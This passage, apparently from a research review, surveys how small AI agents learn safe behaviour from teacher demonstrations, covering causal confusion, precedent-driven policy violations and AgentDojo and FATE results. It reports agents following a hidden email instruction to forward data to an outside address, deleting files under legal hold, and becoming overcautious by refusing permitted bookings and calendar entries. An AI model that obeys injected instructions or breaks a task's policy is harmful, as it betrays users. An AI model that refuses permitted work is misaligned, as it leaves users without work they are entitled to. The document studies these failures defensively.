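Nine tenths of any deviation in this system disappears by itself, so the ordinary controller does little. The safe controller has to guard against a disturbance that keeps pushing in the same direction, and it cancels the remaining tenth completely once *Q* reaches 0.09. If a student trained only on tasks with *Q* above 0.1, every demonstration would contain the same correction, and nothing in its training data would indicate that the correction is smaller below 0.09.

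The true ratio between the two Lipschitz constants is (1 + *A*)/*A* in this case, which is 11 at *A* = 0.1 and 6 at *A* = 0.2. The safe controller is therefore harder to learn by this measure, even where the theorem isn't enough to prove it. In simulations of random systems with four and eight dimensions, the estimated ratio was also consistently above 1.

A large Lipschitz constant only means that the map is steep somewhere, so it doesn't determine how well a student will do on average. Slutzky and colleagues tested this by training neural networks to predict the controllers of a ten-dimensional system from 64,000 tasks. On 16,000 new tasks, the average squared error was 12.7% of the squared size of the right answer for the safe controller and 0.14% for the ordinary one. Training error was lower for the safe controller, so poor training can't explain the difference. This is their cleanest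 result, because *Q* fully determines both controllers.

It's less clear how far the result extends to other kinds of safety. The theorem covers robustness to disturbances, which is a different kind of requirement from warning about certain email addresses. Some rules do make the right action depend less on the task. For example, an agent that must ask permission before every save does the same thing whatever it is saving, so the rule is about as smooth as possible.

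### Flying around obstacles

The third experiment used a simulated quadcopter that flies to a target. One teacher ignored safety, one avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and one had learned to withstand a push of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight. Students trained on flights to 30 targets and were tested on 10 others.

On familiar targets, every student's squared error was below 0.01% of the squared size of the teacher's action. On new targets, it was 0.25% for the student of the unsafe teacher, 1.4% for the one that had to avoid the cubes, and 1.9% for the one that had to withstand pushes. These figures correspond to errors of roughly 5%, 12% and 14% in the rotor commands.

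Obstacles can make the safe route change sharply between nearby targets. Two such targets may need routes on opposite sides of a cube, and a student that averages the two routes will fly into it. Slutzky and colleagues don't report collisions, and an error of 12% might cause one near a cube but make no difference in open air.

### Rules the student can't see

The quadcopter student received its own position and movement and its target's location, but it had to work out the positions of the cubes from where the teacher flew. The customer-records student likewise had to work out seven rules from its teacher's actions, although the teacher could read them. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives an everyday example of this problem, in which a learner who can't see the speed limit can't imitate a driver who can.

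Demonstrations can reveal a hidden rule if it stays the same. One of the customer-records rules requires a warning before the agent saves a possible sale worth more than $5,000. If the demonstrations include a $3,000 sale without a warning and an $8,000 sale with one, the limit could be anywhere between those amounts, and more examples would narrow the range. The student may also have learned part of a rule in pretraining. It can probably recognize the name of a US state, for example, but it can't have learned this company's $5,000 limit that way.

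A student can't learn a hidden rule from demonstrations if the rule varies between deployments. Suppose half of the training runs come from a company with a limit of $5,000 and half from one with a limit of $50,000, and nothing in the input identifies the company. For a $20,000 sale, half of the examples contain a warning and half don't. The student minimises its loss by giving a warning a probability of one half, and more data won't improve on that. The developer has to include the limit in the student's input and vary it during training, because a student that always sees the same limit can predict every warning without using it.

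Hidden rules might also explain some of the gap in the customer-records experiment. Only the safe teacher had extra instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety from that of copying a teacher that follows hidden rules. A useful control would be a teacher with hidden rules unrelated to safety. The original benchmark had some, such as filling in the job title before the first name, but Slutzky and colleagues removed them because breaking them does no harm. If students of a teacher like this also did worse on new tasks, the difficulty would come from hidden rules in general.

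Corrected trajectories have an advantage here, because they usually include the teacher's reasoning. In the Harbour Foods example, the reasoning could state the rule about ".test" addresses, so the student would not have to infer it from the actions. The customer-records student trained on actions alone, so students that train on good explanations may do better than it did.

### The brake light

A student can also learn to respond to the wrong cue even when the right one is visible. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings very well, but when the network is driving, the light comes on only after it has braked.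 A network trained without the dashboard in view has to brake in response to pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

The researchers reproduced the problem in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. A student that could see the number predicted held-out expert play better than one that couldn't, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving-simulator experiment in which students that saw the car's past path predicted the expert better than those that didn't, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The copycat driver that waits forever at a green light is another example of this confusion.

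The cue can also be something in the current task. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl, so it may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. The company name in the Harbour Foods example could mislead a student in the same way. The customer-records student, by contrast, had its earlier actions in its input and could have learned to warn after a certain sequence of them.

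De Haan and colleagues argue that recordings alone can't generally reveal which cue the expert used. Their method trains a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then searches for the right subset. It does this either by asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or by running the network with different subsets and comparing the scores. A developer could do something similar for an agent by changing only the email address on a page and asking the teacher for the next action again.

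### An agent that follows its own precedent

Some agents rely on their own earlier decisions even when they can read the relevant facts. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied small agents that handle requests from a larger model in the cloud. For each request, the agent can act, skip the item or ask the user. In one type of task, the agent deletes old files but must keep any under a legal hold, a rule the prompt doesn't state.

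All 13 models in the study acted on a forbidden item more often after a similar-looking permitted item than after an ordinary one, though for some the difference was tiny. In one task, the agent went through ten files, and the seventh was under an active legal hold, so deleting it was forbidden. The third file was ordinary in one version of the task, while in the other the legal department had lifted a hold on it, so deleting it was correct. Across three kinds of work built this way, the most affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, acted on the forbidden item in 5% of runs after an ordinary item and in 53% after the permitted lookalike.

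To find out why, the researchers edited the agent's history so that it appeared to have skipped the lookalike. The agent then skipped the forbidden item more often too. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect. The models were apparently repeating their earlier decision instead of checking the new item. This resembles the brake light example, but it appeared in released models that had no special training on safe demonstrations.

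Tian and colleagues then trained eleven of the models on decisions made by Qwen3.8-27B, a model that the lookalike hardly affected. Every training queue contained a forbidden item and a permitted lookalike, in either order. Each queue also had a twin in which the restriction on the forbidden item was lifted. The loss covered only four decisions in each conversation. On new queues from the same three kinds of work, every student avoided the forbidden item in at least 99.9% of runs. The students also acted on the permitted lookalike at least as often as before, so they had not become safe by refusing to act.

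The researchers also tested the students on timesheets and work orders, which were not in the training data. They counted the training as effective if it removed at least half of the lookalike's effect, allowing for sampling error. On the new work, eight of the eleven students met this standard (three of them in a joint test), two did not, and the smallest had shown no clear effect to remove. This is the best evidence so far that safe decisions learned from a teacher can carry over to new agent tasks. But the new work came from the same generator and had the same structure, with a restriction and sometimes a notice lifting it. Most of the models also rarely acted on forbidden items after an ordinary one, so the training mainly made an existing judgement more reliable rather than teaching a new rule.

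The permitted lookalikes turned out to be essential. The table shows how often three students avoided the forbidden item after a lookalike.

| Student | Before training (%) | Full training (%) | Training without lookalikes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| granite-4.2-8B | 81.8 | 100.0 | 42.1 |

The granite model became much less safe after training, even though its teacher was one of the least affected models in the study.

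### When imitation isn't enough

Training on safe runs alone can have little effect on violations. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own successful runs rather than a stronger model's. The study used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails and files an agent reads. A program built from a written policy checked every action.

Before training, 37.2% of the student's runs on new tasks contained a violation. Training on successful runs that also followed the policy reduced this to 28.8%, hardly better than training on all successful runs (30.8%). The rate fell to 10.3% when Yu added preference training, which makes a compliant run more probable relative to a rejected run that broke the policy. When the rejected runs were failures without any violation, the rate was 31.9%, so the student seems to have needed examples of policy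 violations.

Some of the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks. After the student trained on banking and travel tasks, its violation rate on office tasks fell from 34.8% to 28.8% with imitation alone, and to 16.7% with preference training. The gains came mostly from tools that the training tasks also used. The share of runs with a forbidden calendar entry fell from 22.6% to 8.3%, and the share with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero. But the share with a forbidden file deletion, which had no counterpart in the training tasks, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. These figures come from one training run, but the student seems to have learned caution about particular tools more than an understanding of the policy.

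The student also avoided some actions that the policy allowed. In the main experiment, it stopped creating calendar entries in travel tasks, and its success on tasks that needed a change, such as a booking or a calendar entry, fell from 64.3% to zero. Yu concludes that a restricted action has to appear in both permitted and forbidden situations before a student can learn when it is allowed, and that even this may not be enough, since the training runs included 25 legitimate calendar entries.

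A smaller experiment with an airline's booking system did use a stronger teacher. The same 8B student trained on runs in which a 26B Gemma model succeeded without breaking the rules. After training, the student made 0.73 booking changes per conversation instead of 3.20, and the share that violated a rule fell from 88.5% to 40.9%. Forbidden changes therefore fell from 2.83 to 0.30 per conversation, while permitted changes stayed at about 0.4. The student had mostly learned to leave bookings alone, which was a clear improvement here. However, half of the test tasks were also in the training data, so this experiment doesn't show whether the behaviour carries over to new tasks.

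### Stating the rules in the prompt

A student model doesn't have to infer the safety rules from demonstrations if they are written in its prompt. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write plans for robots, and each prompt included the safety constraints. In one of the four kinds of problem, for example, a ferry must never carry too many cars. A conventional planning program produced the demonstrations, and a second program checked each one.

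After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B broke a safety constraint in 8 of 200 new problems and Llama-8B in 13. Reinforcement learning, in which the models wrote their own plans and got higher rewards for safer ones, reduced these counts to 1 and 4, respectively. The models had trained on all four kinds of problem, so the test problems were new but their rules were familiar.

Changing the wording of the problems caused more trouble. The models had trained on problems written in a formal planning language. When the researchers gave the trained Qwen model the same problems in ordinary English, its violations rose from 1 to 8 and its success rate fell from 95.5% to 84.0%.

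### Does a larger student learn safety better?

No one seems to have tested directly whether student size affects how well safe behaviour carries over to new agent tasks. Slutzky and colleagues used only a 1B student in their customer-records experiment and compared safe teachers with unsafe ones, not strong teachers with weak ones. Their results therefore neither support nor contradict the learnability gap.

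The other studies include students of different sizes but were not designed to compare them. In the robot-planning experiment, the two students had 8 and 13 violations in 200 problems, a difference that chance could explain, and they came from different model families. The smaller model, Llama, may also look safer than it is, because the checker stops at a plan's first failure and more of Llama's plans failed for another reason before they could break a safety constraint.

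The study by Tian and colleagues covers the widest range, from 2.5 to 36 billion parameters, with the same teacher and training data for every student. But all eleven students scored almost perfectly on familiar work, which leaves no room for a difference. The two that fell short on new work had 9 and 32 billion parameters. Before training, larger Qwen models tended to be less affected by the lookalikes, yet the most affected model of all had 30 billion parameters, and the 2.5B model did better than many larger ones. (Some of the large models use only about 3 billion parameters at a time, so their total size may exaggerate their ability.)

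Yu repeated the AgentDojo experiment with a 4B Qwen model, and its violation rate fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, almost the same drop as the 8B model's. But the 4B model completed fewer tasks after training, down from 48.6% to 38.0%, while the 8B model improved from 35.5% to 39.9%. This difference may not be due to size, because the 4B model was also a different release and started with a higher completion rate.

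## Which changes to the corrections help a weak agent?

Cost usually limits the size of the student a developer can run, but the same student may learn more from different corrections. The developer can shorten the text, leave some steps out of the loss, correct the student at a different point in the run, or have the student repair its own mistakes. Researchers have mostly tested these changes on mathematics, search and programming, and only the study of self-repair counts unsafe actions.

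### Shorter traces from a middle-sized teacher

In *MiCoTA*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the gap between teacher and student in both model size and solution length. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on long mathematical solutions by a 32B reasoning model, then merged the result with the original 14B model by combining their weights without further training. The merged model's solutions were about half as long. It solved the training problems again, and three smaller Qwen2.5 students trained on these solutions.

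The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Training data | 1.5B student | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.4 | 45.9 |
| 32B teacher's long solutions | 21.3 | 31.9 | 40.5 |
| Mixture of long and short solutions | 32.5 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Merged 14B model's solutions | 33.0 | 43.3 | 49.4 |

The merged model's solutions are clearly easier to learn from than the long ones. Their advantage over the mixture used in Mix Distillation is smaller, and that method's own benefit is disputed. AIME and AMC again count as much in the average as the larger tests, so five AMC problems and one AIME problem account for 3.2 of the 3.5 points that the 7B student gained over no training. On the other three tests, the merged model's solutions beat no training by 2.9 points for the 1.5B student, 1.6 for the 3B and 0.5 for the 7B, and they are within a point of the mixture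 for all three students.

Most of the benefit came from merging, not from the smaller teacher. The 1.5B and 3B students scored 24.6 and 33.1 when trained on long solutions from the unmerged 14B model, 3.3 and 1.2 points better than with the 32B teacher. Merging added another 8.4 and 10.2 points. Length is the obvious explanation, but merging also brought the text closer to the style of the original Qwen2.5 models, a style the students share. Ding and colleagues found that the merged model's solutions were more like what the students would write themselves. Familiar wording may therefore explain part of the gain, as it may for Interleaved-Policy Distillation and for CARD's rewritten solutions.

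### Leaving bad steps out of the loss

In their software-repair experiment, Slinko and colleagues changed which steps the student imitates without editing the text of the runs. The critic model, Claude Sonnet 4, estimated the shortest correct path through each task and labelled every step as good, unnecessary or harmful. Harmful steps in failed runs got a weight of 0 in the loss, and all other steps got a weight of 1. A harmful step stays in the history, so the mistake is still part of the student's input, and the student trains on what the teacher did next, including any recovery.

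The 32B student trained this way beat one trained only on successful runs by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). But it also trained on twice as many runs, and repeating the same training can change the score by about a point. A cleaner comparison used only failed runs and trained several students with the weights and several without. The students averaged 29.7% with the weights and 28.5% without them. The method seems to help a little, though the researchers didn't try it on a small student.

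When the researchers also left out the steps that the critic had flagged in successful runs, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. The researchers labeled only 60% of flagged steps as harmful, and a flag is more likely to be a false alarm in a successful run. The terminal agents' scores fell far more when their training left out the teacher's checks.

A weight of zero has another drawback for safety. If a weak agent already enters invalid addresses without asking, leaving that step out of the loss doesn't make it any less likely. Yu's agent broke far fewer rules when training also lowered the probability of runs that had broken them.

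### Correcting the student at its first error

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* presents SCoRe, a method that changes where the correction is made. The student first learns the basic routine from a small set of the teacher's runs, then attempts new tasks alone. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the whole run, then replaces the earliest wrong step, and the student continues from there. Most tasks needed a single correction, and the researchers set aside any that remained unsolved after five attempts at correction.

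This way, the student learns from states it reached itself. If the student in the Harbour Foods example fills in the email field before the name, the teacher takes the next step from the form as the student left it. The student then acts again, so the later pages also result from its own choices.

The paper argues that errors then grow in proportion to the length of a run rather than its square. That bound assumes the student already has a low error rate in the states it reaches. Training on corrected runs makes this more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

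The experiments compare SCoRe with ordinary imitation of the teacher's full runs, with the same number of training tasks for each method. The students could search the web and run Python code. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average scores on eight tests of mathematics and factual questions, and Qwen3-8B's average scores on four harder search tests.

| Model | Reasoning tests, Qwen2.5-7B student | Search tests, Qwen3-8B student |
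|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.1 | 27.3 |
| Student trained on the teacher's runs | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Student trained on corrected runs | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| Same, followed by reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 30.5 |

Corrected runs gave better results on all twelve tests, which is unlikely to be luck even though some of the differences are tiny. But in the search tests, two thirds of the gain came from WebWalker, a collection that also supplied some of the training questions.

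Reinforcement learning improved the student more than the corrections did. Each attempt started just before the student's original mistake, so the student had fewer steps to complete. A correct final answer received the full reward. A wrong answer received half if the student had made the same correction as the teacher, or a tenth if it had only avoided its original mistake. One student had answered a question about an actor's best-known role with the first plausible result, and the teacher's corrections alone had not led it to the right answer. After reinforcement learning, it ran an extra search to confirm the role before answering.

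Other methods train only on the student's own runs, with the teacher scoring each token. Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents*, point out that the student's command has already run by the time the score arrives. In their version, the teacher approves or corrects each turn before the command runs, though this isn't needed to prevent damage in training, since the environment contains nothing of value.

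### Small agents that get stuck

A weak agent can also fail by trying the same thing again and again, even if no single step is wrong. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, using eight students of 0.6B to 8B parameters that they had fine-tuned on successful runs by GPT-4.1. They scored each turn from 0 to 1 by its largest overlap in wording with any earlier turn. The students repeated themselves much more than the teacher. In the Qwen family, repetition was higher in smaller students and later in a run, when some scores came close to 0.9.

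Their remedy, ProD, has the student attempt each training task and compares its run τ̃ with the teacher's run τ. If ℓ is the average log-probability that the student gives to a token in a run, the new part of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(\tau) - \ell(\tilde\tau)] - f\big), \qquad f = c_0\big(\alpha \max\{0, \Delta S\} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong answer}]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scale. Δ*S* is the student's average repetition score minus the teacher's. The loss falls as the student favours the teacher's run more strongly over its own, and the margin *f* sets how strong that preference should be. With *c*₀ and α both at 0.5, a student run that scores 0.4 higher on repetition than the teacher's and ends in a wrong answer has a margin of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.35. A correct run with no extra repetition has a margin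 of zero. The loss still includes ordinary imitation of the teacher's run.

All eight students improved. On average, they gained 4.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the two kinds of question in the training data, and 4.9 points on three related sets of questions. The researchers tuned the training settings on the familiar tests but not on the related ones, so tuning can't explain the second gain. Model size made little difference, with Qwen3-0.6B gaining 3.7 points on the familiar tests and Qwen3-4B gaining 3.8.

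Cao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a weaker teacher, GPT-4o-mini.

| Test | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student, ordinary fine-tuning | Student, ProD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (web search) | GPT-4.1 | 71.0 | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| HotpotQA (web search) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| MATH (with code) | GPT-4.1 | 90.4 | 65.7 | 70.8 |
| MATH (with code) | GPT-4o-mini | 75.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |

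ProD helps with either teacher. The table is also relevant to the learnability gap, because even a 1.7B-parameter student did better with the stronger teacher every time. GPT-4.1, the stronger teacher, probably supplied more examples, since the researchers kept only successful runs. Even so, its 15-point lead over GPT-4o-mini in mathematics shrank to 2 or 3 points between their students.

Another experiment in the study comes closest to testing shorter demonstrations for agents. GPT-4.1 solved the questions from its longer search runs again more concisely, cutting those runs from an average of 4.98 steps to 2.65. Qwen3-4B scored 66.4% with the shorter runs and 66.6% with the originals, and a 3B Llama student scored 62.0% and 61.6%. Shortening did no harm here, but GPT-4.1 was instructed to search at least once every time, so the students always saw where the facts came from.

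Penalizing repetition could discourage a safety-trained agent from making checks it should make. An agent that checks ten customers' addresses will take ten similar steps, all of them useful. The margin rises only when the student repeats itself more than the teacher does, so these steps don't raise it if the teacher checks just as often. But the loss still makes the student's whole run less probable, including any sensible checks in it.

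### Repairing an agent's own unsafe runs

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* applies correction to safety with a method called FATE, in which the agent corrects its own failed runs. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and programs called verifiers score each run from 0 to 1 on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal, and valid use of tools. When a run falls short on any of these, the agent receives the task, its failed run and the scores, and writes eight possible repairs. The verifiers then run each repair in a fresh copy of the environment and score it.

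In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to find a flight's arrival time in an email and add it to a travel note. The email ends with a hidden instruction to forward the note to an outside address. The agent prepares to forward the note and never updates it. In the repair that FATE selects, the agent takes the arrival time from the email, updates the note and sends nothing.

Three filters choose among the repairs. The first sets minimum scores for usefulness, needless refusal and tool use, so an agent can't pass by refusing the whole task. The second drops any repair if another is at least as good on all four scores and better on one. If several remain, the third prefers those with a high value of

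$$r = \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m z_m - \lambda \max_m w_m (1 - z_m)$$

where *z* is a score, *w* its weight and λ the size of a penalty for the worst shortfall. Security has the largest weight in tasks with a hidden instruction, but it has no minimum of its own. An unsafe repair could therefore reach the training data if its tool calls looked valid and none of the eight repairs was better.

The agent then fine-tunes on the selected repairs, and a round of reinforcement learning rewards repairs with higher values of *r*. The cycle runs twice. As the paper defines the loss, the agent still sees the failed run and the verifiers' feedback when it trains on the repair. This matters for learning the trigger, because in the travel example the feedback points out that the agent followed an injected instruction, which the agent would have to notice for itself in real use. By contrast, the method that trained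 models on their own refusals removed its helpful instruction before training.

#### Results on new tasks

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on tasks it had not trained on. They used AgentDojo, which contains hidden instructions, and AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out | Harmful requests properly refused |
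|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 13.2 | 71.9 | 15.6 |
| Its own failed runs, unrepaired | 83.4 | 10.8 | 75.0 | 12.5 |
| Its own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| Its own repairs, chosen by security alone | 55.2 | 28.6 | 14.1 | 70.3 |
| A stronger model's repairs | 56.8 | 34.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |
| FATE, fine-tuning only | 57.2 | 36.1 | 17.2 | 75.0 |
| FATE, complete | 54.0 | 39.2 | 12.5 | 81.2 |

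Training on repairs helped a great deal, even when the repairs weren't filtered. An agent trained on repairs chosen for security alone resisted almost as many attacks as one trained with the full method, but it completed far fewer of the users' tasks (28.6% against 39.2%). More than half of the attacks still succeeded against the agent trained with the full method.

The stronger model's repairs brought no clear benefit over the agent's own. The paper doesn't name the stronger model or make clear whether its repairs went through the same filters and reinforcement learning as the agent's. If they didn't, the fair comparison is with the agent's own repairs after fine-tuning only, and the two results are almost equal. If they did, the agent's own repairs worked slightly better.

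Small differences in this table deserve caution. Nearly all the AgentHarm rates in the paper are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test of about 64 requests. On a test of that size, the number of harmful requests carried out differs by three between the complete method and the stronger model's repairs. In the paper's tables, the experiment with a quarter of the usual verifier checks also has exactly the same four results as the one without filters, so one of the two rows may be a mistake.

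After training, the agent completed 83.6% of harmless tasks, up from 74.2%, and refused 8.2% without good reason, down from 10.4%, so it did not become safe by refusing to work. Combining these refusals with the harmful requests it carried out gives a trigger score of about 79, up from 18 before training. The score is rough because the two rates come from different benchmarks, but a change that large is hard to explain by the choice of tasks.

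Smaller agents improved less on AgentDojo, as other Qwen3 models show.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, before → after (%) | Harmful requests carried out, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 88.4 → 71.8 | 84.4 → 46.9 |
| 1.7B | 86.2 → 65.3 | 81.2 → 34.4 |
| 4B | 83.8 → 59.8 | 78.1 → 25.0 |
| 8B | 81.2 → 54.0 | 71.9 → 12.5 |
| 32B | 68.4 → 38.4 | 62.5 → 9.4 |

One likely reason, which the paper lists as a limitation, is that a weak agent may be unable to write a good repair for a complicated failure. A stronger teacher could help these agents most, but the paper compares the two sources of repairs only at 8B.

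The paper also reports that the skill transfers to ATBench, a benchmark in which a model reads records of other agents' runs and judges whether they are safe. The trained Qwen3-8B judged 77.8% of the records correctly, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4. But the comparison leaves out the untrained Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell how much FATE contributed. And a model that can spot an unsafe action in another agent's record may still take that action itself.

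### Three versions of one correction

These remedies can conflict. A shorter trace is often easier for a small student to learn, but shortening it may remove the inspection or reasoning that reveals the trigger. No published study seems to have tested this trade-off for safety corrections, so what follows is an argument about design rather than a finding.

In the earlier Harbour Foods example, a page lists the address endings to reject. A teacher could write the correction in three ways. Each version needs to be paired with an almost identical run in which the address is valid and the agent should carry on.

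| Version | Address ending in ".test" | Same address ending in ".com" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | Warns the user | Enters the address |
| Short check | Opens the list, finds ".test", warns the user | Opens the list, doesn't find ".com", enters the address |
| Long deliberation | Wonders about typing errors, other domains and whether a warning would be rude; opens the list, doubts it, reads it again; warns the user | Goes through the same doubts, opens the list, enters the address |

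A warning without an explanation is the easiest correction to imitate, and the example paired with it discourages the student from always warning. But the student may learn only that addresses ending in ".test" are bad, and then enter one ending in ".localhost" without giving a warning.

With the short check, opening the list is the right action in both runs, so every example trains the agent to open it. That also works for ".localhost" if the list includes it.

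The long deliberation contains the same check among hundreds of words that could apply to any address. A large student model may cope with this. A very small one could imitate the doubts and never reach the decision, as some small student models did in mathematics.

A developer who asks only for the shortest safe run will probably get just the warning, and a filter that checks only the outcome will accept it. It is safer to ask for a short trace in which the agent always opens the list, much as GPT-4.1 had to make at least one search.

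When the teacher corrects only the first error, it has a similar choice about what counts as the error. If the error is typing the address, the smallest correction is a warning alone. If the error is failing to check the list first, the teacher replaces the typing step with opening the list, and the student makes the decision itself on the next turn. The teacher can still intervene if the student ignores what it has read.

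Methods that collect failures will miss the partner runs, because entering a valid address is not a failure. SCoRe, for instance, keeps only a small share of the tasks that the student solved without help. Adding the student's own successful runs would not be enough, since the student probably entered those addresses without opening the list. The list would then appear only in runs that end with a warning, and the student could learn to warn whenever it had opened the list. The teacher has to add the check to the successful runs too.

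A direct test would train a 1B and an 8B student on each version, with equal numbers of examples and updates. It would then measure how often each student warns about valid and invalid addresses, using endings and forms that were not in the training data. If students trained on bare warnings did as well as the others on new endings, the check would not be worth its extra length.
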